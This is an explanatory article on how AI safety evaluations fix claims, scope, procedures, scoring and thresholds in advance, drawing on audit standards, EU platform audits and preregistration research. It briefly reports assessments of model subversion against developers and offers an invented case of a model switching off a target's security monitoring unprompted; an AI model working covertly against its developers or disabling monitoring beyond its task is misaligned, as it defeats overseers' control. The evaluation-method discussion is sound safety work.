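# Pre-specified criteria in AI safety evaluation reports

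## What an AI safety evaluation report contains and what can be fixed in advance

An AI safety evaluation is one or more tests that measure what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. An evaluation report describes the tests, how the evaluators ran them, and what the results mean for risk. Evaluators and auditors disagree about how much of this should be written down before testing starts. Pre-specification means writing down the method and the criterion for judging the results before anyone knows them. Pre-registration is a stricter version in which the evaluators file a dated plan where others can later check it.

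### Who writes the reports and who uses them

Developers publish a report, usually called a "system card", with most major models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these cards often give little detail on how the developer arrived at its results. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models and publish some of what they find. The rest of the reports come from independent evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that works with developers' unreleased models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. These evaluators may not be fully independent. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

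The developer is usually the first to read an evaluation report. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. A developer may make the model refuse certain requests from the general public if it scores high in hacking or biology, or postpone the release if the model shows signs of lying. Customers, regulators and the public read the same reports but cannot rerun the tests or ask the evaluators what a sentence meant, so they depend much more on knowing the basis for a conclusion.

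A report's contents depend on the kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the main methods in its *Issue Brief*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with standard scoring, so that people can compare results across models and over time. In red-teaming, testers look for flaws by attacking the system as an adversary would. A controlled trial gives one group of people an AI model and another group only a tool such as web search, then compares their performance. The Forum also distinguishes between tests of a model's maximum capability, which evaluators run before the developer adds safeguards, and tests of the safeguards themselves. Maximum-capability tests call for serious elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's best performance, including by training it further.

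Some of these methods are much easier to plan than others. A benchmark already provides most of a plan, but red-teamers can't list every successful attack in advance because their job is to discover them. The Frontier Model Forum treats the two methods as complementary, since red-teaming can reveal risks that evaluators then measure more systematically. Statisticians make a similar distinction between exploratory and confirmatory testing. In exploratory testing, the tester chooses the next question or method based on earlier results, while in confirmatory testing, the tester checks a stated claim using a method and a decision rule fixed beforehand. A single report may contain both kinds of testing, and evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for what information a report should include.

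### Five things that can be fixed beforehand

When evaluators call a test pre-specified, they could mean that they fixed any of five things in advance: the claim, the scope, the procedure, the scoring rule, or the threshold together with the action it triggers.

The claim is the statement that the evidence should support or undermine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined a safety claim in September 2026 as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. OpenAI also wants each claim to spell out which risks and conditions fall under it, what it assumes and where it stops applying. The scope sets which models, risks and conditions the evaluators will examine, and for how long. The procedure is the series of steps that produce a result, including the tasks, the budget, the number of attempts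 and the harness, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules). Scoring is strictly the last step of the procedure, but it deserves separate treatment because evaluators can change a scoring rule after all the runs have finished, without rerunning the model. A threshold is a level that triggers a conclusion or an action when reached. Developers publish many of their thresholds in safety frameworks, the policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards.

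An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. Its evaluators assemble 40 hacking tasks, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards if the model solves 50% or more of them. Before the first run, the plan contains these choices, among others:

| Part of the plan | Choice in the example |
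|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the model cannot reliably break into ordinary company networks |
| Scope | Attacks on computer systems only; tricking people into revealing passwords is outside it |
| Procedure | One attempt at each task |
| Scoring rule | A task counts as solved only if the model retrieves a secret file from the target machine; partial progress scores zero |
| Threshold and action | 20 or more of the 40 tasks solved: stronger safeguards before release |

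Suppose the model solves 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. The developer does not have to add anything. But if the evaluators allow a second attempt and the model solves three more, the score is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. If they keep to one attempt but give half a point for each of four tasks on which the model reached the final step, the score is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If they decide that four of the unsolved tasks depend on tricking a person and exclude them as out of scope, the score is 18 out of 36, also 50%. Excluding tasks can also lower a score. A model that solved 21 tasks would drop to 17 out of 36, about 47%, if the evaluators excluded four that it had solved.

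There may be a good reason for any one of these changes, but in every case the developer could truthfully state that it had set the 50% threshold in advance. A threshold constrains very little while the scope, procedure and scoring rule can still change. The developer can also change the claim without changing the score. For example, it might later cite the 45% as evidence that the model gives little help to human criminals, which the test did not examine because the model worked alone throughout.

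Real assessments also fix some of the five and leave others open. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would assess its work from inside the company. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduced the terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developers' intentions:

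- Training gave the model no incentive for it.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims were written down before the work began, but none of them has a pass mark, and how strong an evaluation has to be is a matter of judgement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) phrases the same four items more loosely, as questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. Unlike a claim, a question doesn't commit anyone to an answer that evidence could refute.

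METR's agreement instead deliberately leaves the procedure open within a fixed scope. It covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for successful outputs). Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and adjusts its searches and experiments as it goes. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what Transluce planned to assess and expected to publish.

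Setting the scope early also determines what will go unexamined, so it matters who sets it as well as when. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote that thezvi quoted, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than the one they agreed on.

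A release schedule may also prevent the parties from keeping to agreed terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received four, as NPR found in the organisation's own disclosure. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions evaluators work under, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The lost day is a small example of a deviation, which is any departure from what the parties had specified, whether or not they report it. Outsiders know about this one because SecureBio chose to publish the figures.

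### Testing, assurance and advice

How an outside reader can use a test result, such as 18 tasks out of 40, depends on the type of work that produced it. In an assurance engagement, such as an audit of a company's accounts, an independent practitioner judges a subject against criteria and gives a conclusion that others may rely on. An advisory finding is an observation offered to inform a decision, without a formal conclusion that a standard has been met.

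In the hacking example, an assurance practitioner might conclude that the developer ran all 40 tasks as planned and that the score was below the threshold. An adviser who read the logs might report that the model switched off the target's security monitoring on two tasks, though neither task called for it, and might recommend a closer look before release. The plan had no criterion about security monitoring, but this finding could matter more to the release decision than the score.

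Different professions also tend to do the two types of work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. She describes evaluators accepting a narrow scope and issuing a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from such requirements, but the problem she describes does not depend on her interest in it.

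Combinations of the two already exist for everyday business software. Desai describes a joint offering announced by the American accountants' institute AICPA and a certification body, AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter.

Policy debates tend to blur these distinctions. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" as a general term for proposals including audits of particular uses, certification of models against specific claims, government approval before release, and outside staff inside AI companies. Staff inside a company can do useful work without a stated requirement, but certification is impossible without one. A companion piece, Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for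 Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), cautions that for all of these proposals, it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. For example, a practitioner can correctly conclude that a developer followed its plan exactly, even though the plan was a poor test of hacking ability.

### The September 2026 pledge and four positions

These distinctions became important in practice on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external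 auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, but the signatories said it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two types of work that differ in what must be planned in advance. An auditor in the accounting sense needs criteria before starting, while an evaluator may begin probing without them and see what turns up. "Operating as intended" provides a criterion of sorts, the company's own intention, but the accord does not require the company to write that intention down before the assessor arrives. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that the signatories also did not settle who qualifies as an auditor, what methods to use, or what to report and publish.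 Desai concluded that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour.

The companies' first choices already look quite different. Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September, before the signing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI chose four specialist AI organisations and presented their work as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI also told NPR, in a statement that Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards currently exist for this kind of embedded evaluation. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

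People hold broadly four positions on what an assessor should settle before starting. Those who argue from assurance standards such as ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance work outside financial audits and reviews, say criteria must come first because an assessor needs something to measure against to form an opinion. Those who argue from experimental science also want criteria first, because a result is weak evidence for a claim if the testers could choose the test after seeing the result. Many evaluators reply that work on a new model is exploratory, and that they can use its findings to advise those who decide on release but not to certify that the model is safe. Others would fix some parts of the plan in advance, such as the decision rule, and let testers adapt the rest to what they discover.

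## The case from assurance standards: an opinion needs a yardstick that came first

Assurance practitioners give opinions to people who did not see the work. Those readers could each interpret an opinion such as "the safeguards are adequate" differently unless someone has written down what counts as adequate, so practitioners want the criteria settled before they start. Their rules come largely from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for accountants. Its general standard for subjects outside financial audits, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), gives sustainability reports and compliance with laws as examples, and its definitions would not exclude an AI model.

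The board requires criteria because without them "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". It gives the example of customer satisfaction. One assessor might count the complaints that a company resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. Both could work carefully and still reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

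### Five roles and two levels of assurance

The IAASB distinguishes five roles, which can be applied to the invented hacking test, where the model solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the threshold was 20. The developer is the responsible party because it is accountable for the model. The measurer or evaluator is the team that runs the tasks and reports the result. The engaging party commissions the assurance work and could be the developer or a regulator. The practitioner gives the independent conclusion, and the intended users, such as directors or corporate customers, rely on it. One organisation can fill several roles, but every engagement needs at least a responsible party, a practitioner and intended users.

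In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner judges whether the result is free of material error. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. Accountants who checked the developer's reported score would be doing attestation. METR and other evaluators that run their own tests would be doing something closer to a direct engagement if they gave a formal conclusion. The standard would help them less, because the board wrote its detailed requirements for attestation and leaves practitioners to adapt them to direct engagements.

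Assurance comes in two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, for example that the developer measured the score in accordance with the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the score is materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a stated probability. (The AI Assurance Levels, a scale for audits of AI companies, are a separate proposal.) Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other, so a practitioner cannot solve the problem of poor criteria by offering limited assurance.

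### What makes criteria suitable

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are suitable and that the intended users will be able to see them. If they are not, and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must turn the work down as an assurance engagement unless the law compels it. Even then, the report may not cite ISAE 3000. IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, and the hacking test could fall short on any of them:

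| Characteristic | Meaning | How the hacking test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The result helps the intended users decide | The tasks are student puzzles that resemble no company's network |
| Complete | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change users' decisions | The score ignores whether the model evades detection |
| Reliable | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | The plan sets no time limit, so two teams stop at different points |
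| Neutral | The result is free from bias | The developer chose 50% after a trial run scored 45% |
| Understandable | The intended users can understand the result | The score is a weighted index with unexplained weights |

Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria. For example, Apollo Research is to assess the claim that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion. An assurance practitioner would probably need a definition of "strong" before giving an opinion on that claim.

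The origin of the criteria affects how much checking they need. Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. The board calls these established criteria. Practitioners have to examine criteria developed specially for one engagement more closely, and it helps if the intended users acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. Practitioners should also consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias they leave. A threshold from a developer's own safety framework would be a specially developed criterion, and the customers and members of the public who rely on the result usually had no part in choosing the threshold.

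ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to exist before the opinion, but not before the test result. The practitioner checks the criteria before accepting the engagement, which can be long after the test. A developer could run the 40 tasks, see a score of 45%, set the threshold at 50%, and only then hire a practitioner. The criteria would still predate the assurance work. A practitioner who learned the order of events could object that the threshold was not neutral, but checking that the criteria predated the engagement would not reveal the problem. Someone who wants the criteria set before the result has to ask for that separately.

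### Changing course after the work has begun

A practitioner may accept an engagement and then discover that the criteria do not work. Perhaps ten of the hacking tasks turn out to have published solutions, which the model may have memorised. IAASB requires the practitioner to discuss such a problem with the client and decide whether they can resolve it, which presumably leaves some room to repair a criterion openly. The rule for criteria that prove unsuitable is stricter. The practitioner must consider withdrawing, and one who carries on may not issue a clean conclusion. Three forms remain:

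- A qualified conclusion accepts the result "except for" the matter in question.
- An adverse conclusion rejects the result.
- A disclaimer gives no conclusion at all.

If the bad criteria are likely to mislead users, the conclusion must be qualified or adverse. Otherwise, it must be a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. The choice within each pair depends on how serious and widespread the effect is.

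If the client asks to change the terms of the engagement, the practitioner may agree only with a reasonable justification, such as a change in what the users need, and may not disregard evidence from before the change. A shortage of evidence for reasonable assurance does not justify switching to limited assurance. So if a developer asked to drop the ten compromised tasks, the practitioner could consider the request but would still have to take the original result of 18 out of 40 into account.

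The practitioner's own checks, by contrast, can change during the work. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance must revise their initial view of where errors are likely if new evidence contradicts it, and change the planned checks accordingly. The board describes planning as "a continual and iterative process". It also warns against discussing detailed checks with the client beforehand, because that could make them too predictable. An assurance practitioner can therefore follow a lead in the logs much as a red-teamer would.

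This freedom applies to "procedures" in the accountant's sense, meaning the steps taken to gather evidence, such as inspecting records or recalculating a total. The number of attempts and the scoring rule in a hacking test determine how the model's ability is measured, so in an attestation engagement they would normally belong with the criteria rather than the procedures. The practitioner may decide to inspect 40 logs instead of ten, but this does not entitle the developer to give the model a second attempt. In a direct engagement, where one organisation runs the test and gives the conclusion, criteria and procedures are harder to separate, so it would be sensible to record in writing which is which.

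An assurance report can also include findings that no criterion covered, such as the switched-off security monitoring in the hacking example, as long as it keeps them clearly separate from the conclusion.

### Formal reports that give no opinion

Evaluators who cannot state suitable criteria can still issue a formal report through an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The practitioner and the client agree on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out, and the report describes each step and its result, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) requires the report to state that the practitioner gives no opinion and makes no representation about whether the steps were appropriate, and that further steps might have brought other matters to light.

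The standard also applies to non-financial subjects, such as greenhouse gas emissions or how a lottery generates its draws. For the hacking test, an agreed step might be to run the model once on each of 40 listed tasks, with a specified harness and time limit, and count the tasks on which it retrieved the secret file. If it did so on 18 tasks, the finding would be 18. The parties could add a threshold for reporting exceptions but would not need one, and nobody would have to claim that 18 was safe.

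In exchange, the steps must be precise. The IAASB lists "test" and "evaluate" among the words that may be too vague unless the report gives the nature and extent of the work. Different practitioners following the same steps would be expected to reach the same findings. Benchmarks meet this requirement more easily than red-teaming does, but even a benchmark result may not be reproducible if the model answers differently on each run. The practitioner must also refuse steps inappropriate for the engagement's purpose, and one warning sign is that someone has chosen them to bias readers' decisions.

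The board recognises that practitioner and client may change the steps midway as new information comes to light, as long as they agree to each change in writing. The new steps must meet the same conditions as the old ones. The report may identify the original steps that the practitioner changed or could not perform, and explain why, if this matters to readers. A group of evaluators could follow much of this discipline today, but to claim compliance with ISRS 4400 it would have to work within a firm with quality controls at least as demanding as those of accountants.

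Consulting has the fewest restrictions. The consultant and the client agree on the nature and scope of the work, and any report is usually a narrative for the client's own use. It can contain recommendations, which a practitioner doing agreed-upon procedures has to keep clearly separate from the findings. Much pre-release testing already looks like consulting, except that evaluators often publish their findings and outsiders then rely on them.

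Not everyone uses "assurance" as accountants do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a constructive and possibly voluntary review that continues throughout a system's life, and contrasts it with "audit", which has more punitive associations. The paper reports trials of its method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. The method includes a rubric of good practice, so it does have criteria, but because it emphasizes working with the developer to improve the system, parts of it would be closer to consulting under the accountants' rules. A developer that announces "third-party assurance" may therefore be promising either an independent opinion or help with improvement.

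### Brown's argument that only the criteria are missing

Shea Brown, founder and chief executive of BABL AI, gives the fullest recent defence of using these standards for AI in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Brown argues that people working on AI oversight keep trying to reinvent a profession that exists. Accountants have spent decades settling what independence requires, what a report must contain and how firms should control the quality of their work. ISAE 3000 already applies those answers to subjects outside finance.

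Brown accepts that AI systems are more dynamic than balance sheets, but argues that an audit depends on the relationship between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. An auditor cannot audit the claim that a hiring system is fair, but can examine whether it selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is no substitute for such a test, because a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model.

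According to Brown, the field mainly lacks suitable criteria for technical claims about how systems behave. Most of the criteria in use are specially developed, so each practitioner must judge whether they are suitable. The field also needs guidance on applying audit concepts to systems with random outputs, and people who have both assurance and technical skills. Accountants can bring in technical experts but remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has made narrow amendments to its standards on using external experts, effective for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

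BABL AI sells audits under ISAE 3000 and has lobbied the European Commission to base platform audits on the standard. Brown therefore has a commercial reason to say that the framework is ready and that new kinds of assessor need not replace it. But the claim is testable. If only the criteria are missing, practitioners using ISAE 3000 should do well where criteria exist, and should notice and report the problem where they do not.

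### The test case: audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the law. Some of their duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The European Commission's audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), call for reasonable assurance. During the consultation, auditing firms warned that they would find it difficult to establish criteria on their own without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties. They worried that results would not be comparable and that their independence might suffer.

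The first reports came out at the end of 2024 and largely bore out these warnings. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found that the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, had copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and added definitions of terms where Facebook's management had supplied them. For example, the law requires platforms to decide users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook had defined as within 72 hours. The contract between EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate.

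The missing criteria affected what the audits covered. Platforms must offer users a recommender system that does not rely on profiling them. Campaign groups had complained that users' choice of this system did not persist on Facebook and Instagram. EY did not raise the issue, which Holznagel attributes to the lack of any criterion requiring the choice to be effective. EY also stated that it gave no opinion or assurance of any kind on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

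*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all produced under ISAE 3000, and found that auditors tested the same duty in quite different ways. To check that users could control their recommendations, EY compared YouTube's output before and after a change of settings, but on Facebook and Instagram it confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach. At TikTok, KPMG could not determine whether the option had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes made to the system.

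The platforms may not show users advertising based on profiling if they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Meta, EY took reasonable certainty to mean users' stated age. For YouTube, EY reported that the service distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. Even a single firm applied different criteria to two clients, so the criteria were not reliable in the board's sense. The Knight-Georgetown Institute described reading the recommender audits side by side as "comparing apples to artichokes".

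Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not assess something, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. They examined only four reports from two firms and did not see the confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests. If the pattern is real, it would reward auditors for not disclosing what they could not assess. KPMG withheld a clean conclusion, as ISAE 3000 prescribes when evidence is insufficient.

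Brown reads the same audits as a success for the framework and a failure of criteria: "The container was ready; the contents were not." Brown seems right about the criteria, but the framework's success is more doubtful, because one of its functions is to check that criteria are suitable. Auditors could defend copying their criteria from the statute, since practitioners may presume that criteria from law are suitable. Yet a bare phrase like "reasonable certainty" looks much like the vague expectation that the board rules out. Such criteria passed the check, and most of the resulting opinions looked the same as opinions based on good criteria.

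Auditors could have done better under the same law. FTI Consulting, which audited X, used specific readability tests to check whether the platform's terms were in plain language, and disclosed its benchmark. It also reported a substantial number of compliance problems, although Holznagel concedes that this may simply be because X complies less. But effort alone will not settle every case. Solarova and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed metric or threshold for deciding when a system is profiling someone.

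The White House accord carries a similar risk, since a company could decide for itself what "operating as intended" means, as Facebook did with "timely". Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but this would not by itself prevent the problem, since a provider can define weak ones.

### Random and changing systems

Critics also object that, even with good criteria, AI systems do not fit the concepts accountants use to weigh evidence. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it and appropriate if its quality is high enough. Brown acknowledges that these concepts developed around mostly deterministic subjects, and that nobody has settled how many outputs of an AI system make a sufficient sample.

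Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 40 tasks in the hacking test, independently of the others. It would solve 20 on average, which is the threshold. In a single run, it would score 20 or more about 56% of the time and 18 or fewer about 32% of the time, so the release decision would depend heavily on luck. An auditor could confirm that the developer had counted 18 correctly and still know little about which side of the threshold the model belongs on.

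More attempts would help. With ten independent attempts at each task, there would be 400 results, and the chance of an overall score of 45% or lower would fall below 3%. The criterion could then refer to the average success rate and state how much uncertainty is acceptable. This takes ten times as much computing, and the plan has to fix the number of attempts, because a developer that could stop whenever the score looked good could again pass by luck. But the standard would not have to change. IAASB already accepts that practitioners test selectively and that evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. Brown adds that the profession also had to develop new methods for environmental, cybersecurity and sustainability work.

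Change over time is harder to deal with. Solarova and colleagues argue that traditional audit techniques suit systems whose controls continue to work unless someone alters them, whereas recommender systems keep retraining on new data. They propose simulating users and observing how the algorithm responds. These repeatable tests would give auditors better evidence, but someone would still have to decide which responses count as a breach.

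An AI developer can freeze a version of its model for testing, and a practitioner could then give an opinion on that version, with a particular harness and set of safeguards, as of a stated date. ISAE 3000 does not require the practitioner to keep checking after the date of the report, so the opinion may soon be out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, as people find new ways to prompt it and to defeat its safeguards. Assurance about access controls and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about a company's governance lasts longest. These are the researchers' ratings, not measurements, but they suggest why accountants may be more comfortable auditing a developer's processes than its models. They also suggest that an annual audit would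 be too infrequent for model behaviour, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days.

Completeness is the hardest of the five characteristics to satisfy for a new model, because evaluators may not know what the model can do until they have spent time with it. IAASB allows a practitioner to give assurance on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. A practitioner could therefore give a sound opinion on the 40 hacking tasks but have no basis for an opinion on whether the model is safe to release.

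## The case from experimental science: results should not choose their own test

ISAE 3000 does not require a developer to set its threshold before seeing its score. Experimental scientists would object to this omission, because choosing a test after seeing the data makes a wrong answer more likely.

Researchers in medicine and psychology usually accept a 5% chance that a statistical test will find an effect when there is none. That figure holds for a single test chosen in advance. A researcher who tests 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95^20). If the paper reports only that result, readers will still assume the chance of a false positive was 5%.

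Searching for a significant result in this way is called p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, where investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers, and its director resigned. Researchers can also p-hack without bad intentions if they have a sensible reason for every change but stop making changes once the result looks right.

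### Choosing among five set-ups

The invented hacking test shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, independently of the others. Its true ability is below the 50% threshold, and it would solve 18 tasks on average, but in about 32% of runs it would solve 20 or more by luck.

Suppose the evaluators try five set-ups, such as different prompts or memory settings, and none of them makes the model better or worse. If the five scores vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.316)^5, or about 85%. The chance that all five reach it is 0.316^5, or about 0.3%. So the same model would trigger stronger safeguards about 85% of the time if the evaluators report the highest score, and almost never if they report the lowest.

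The next table adds a model that is truly above the threshold, with a 55% chance of solving each task. It gives the chance that the reported score reaches 20 out of 40.

| True solve rate | One set-up, chosen beforehand | Highest of five | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 32% | 85% | 0.3% |
| 55% | 79% | over 99.9% | 30% |

When a test measures a dangerous capability, evaluators who report the highest score will often demand safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. If they report the lowest, a model that does need safeguards will go without them 70% of the time. Excluding tasks that the model solved also lowers the score, as does choosing a weak set-up. When a high score is good news, as in a test of how many harmful requests a model refuses, reporting the highest score instead makes the model look safer than it is.

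Evaluators also have a good reason to look for a strong set-up, because attackers will do the same. Some set-ups draw out more of a model's ability, and then the highest score partly reflects skill rather than luck. But Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an evaluation that is too strict can lead to unnecessary restrictions, and that people may no longer trust the test by the time a real risk appears. The highest of five scores is also not comparable with a single score from last year's model.

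The 85% and the 0.3% assume that the set-ups are independent. Real set-ups share a model and a list of tasks, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together, which would bring both figures closer to 32%. On the other hand, evaluators may try many more than five set-ups.

Thomas and colleagues tested how much the configuration matters when researchers use language models to classify data. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI, and presumably humans wrote all of them. In the other, models judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in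 at least 53% of cases. When they ran a successful configuration on the next model released, the false result did not reappear in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diets.

They therefore propose that researchers register the whole analysis and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the analysis to that model. They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. This was the only confirmatory test, and most of the evidence for the 74% and 73% figures comes from models released before the registration.

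Some of the hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random on the 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and would then fail to repeat it about 69% of the time, which is close to what the researchers saw. This does not weaken their proposal, because a fresh test protects against lucky results as well as tuned ones. But if set-ups often fail to carry over, safety evaluators may underestimate what the next model can do by testing it with the harness that drew the best performance from the last one.

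### What happened when other sciences began to register

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure of success. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

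The later trials also suggest why. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome at the end, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show that registration caused the change. They found little sign that the later trials used tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary medical care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Also, by the dates they list, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those trials can only have registered partway through, so their registrations are weaker evidence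 of what the researchers planned at the start.

Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

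The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two rejected every one they received. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers broke. COMPare did not assess whether the switches made the treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that, in the studies that checked, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

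Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), researchers may later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but may add exploratory analyses. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

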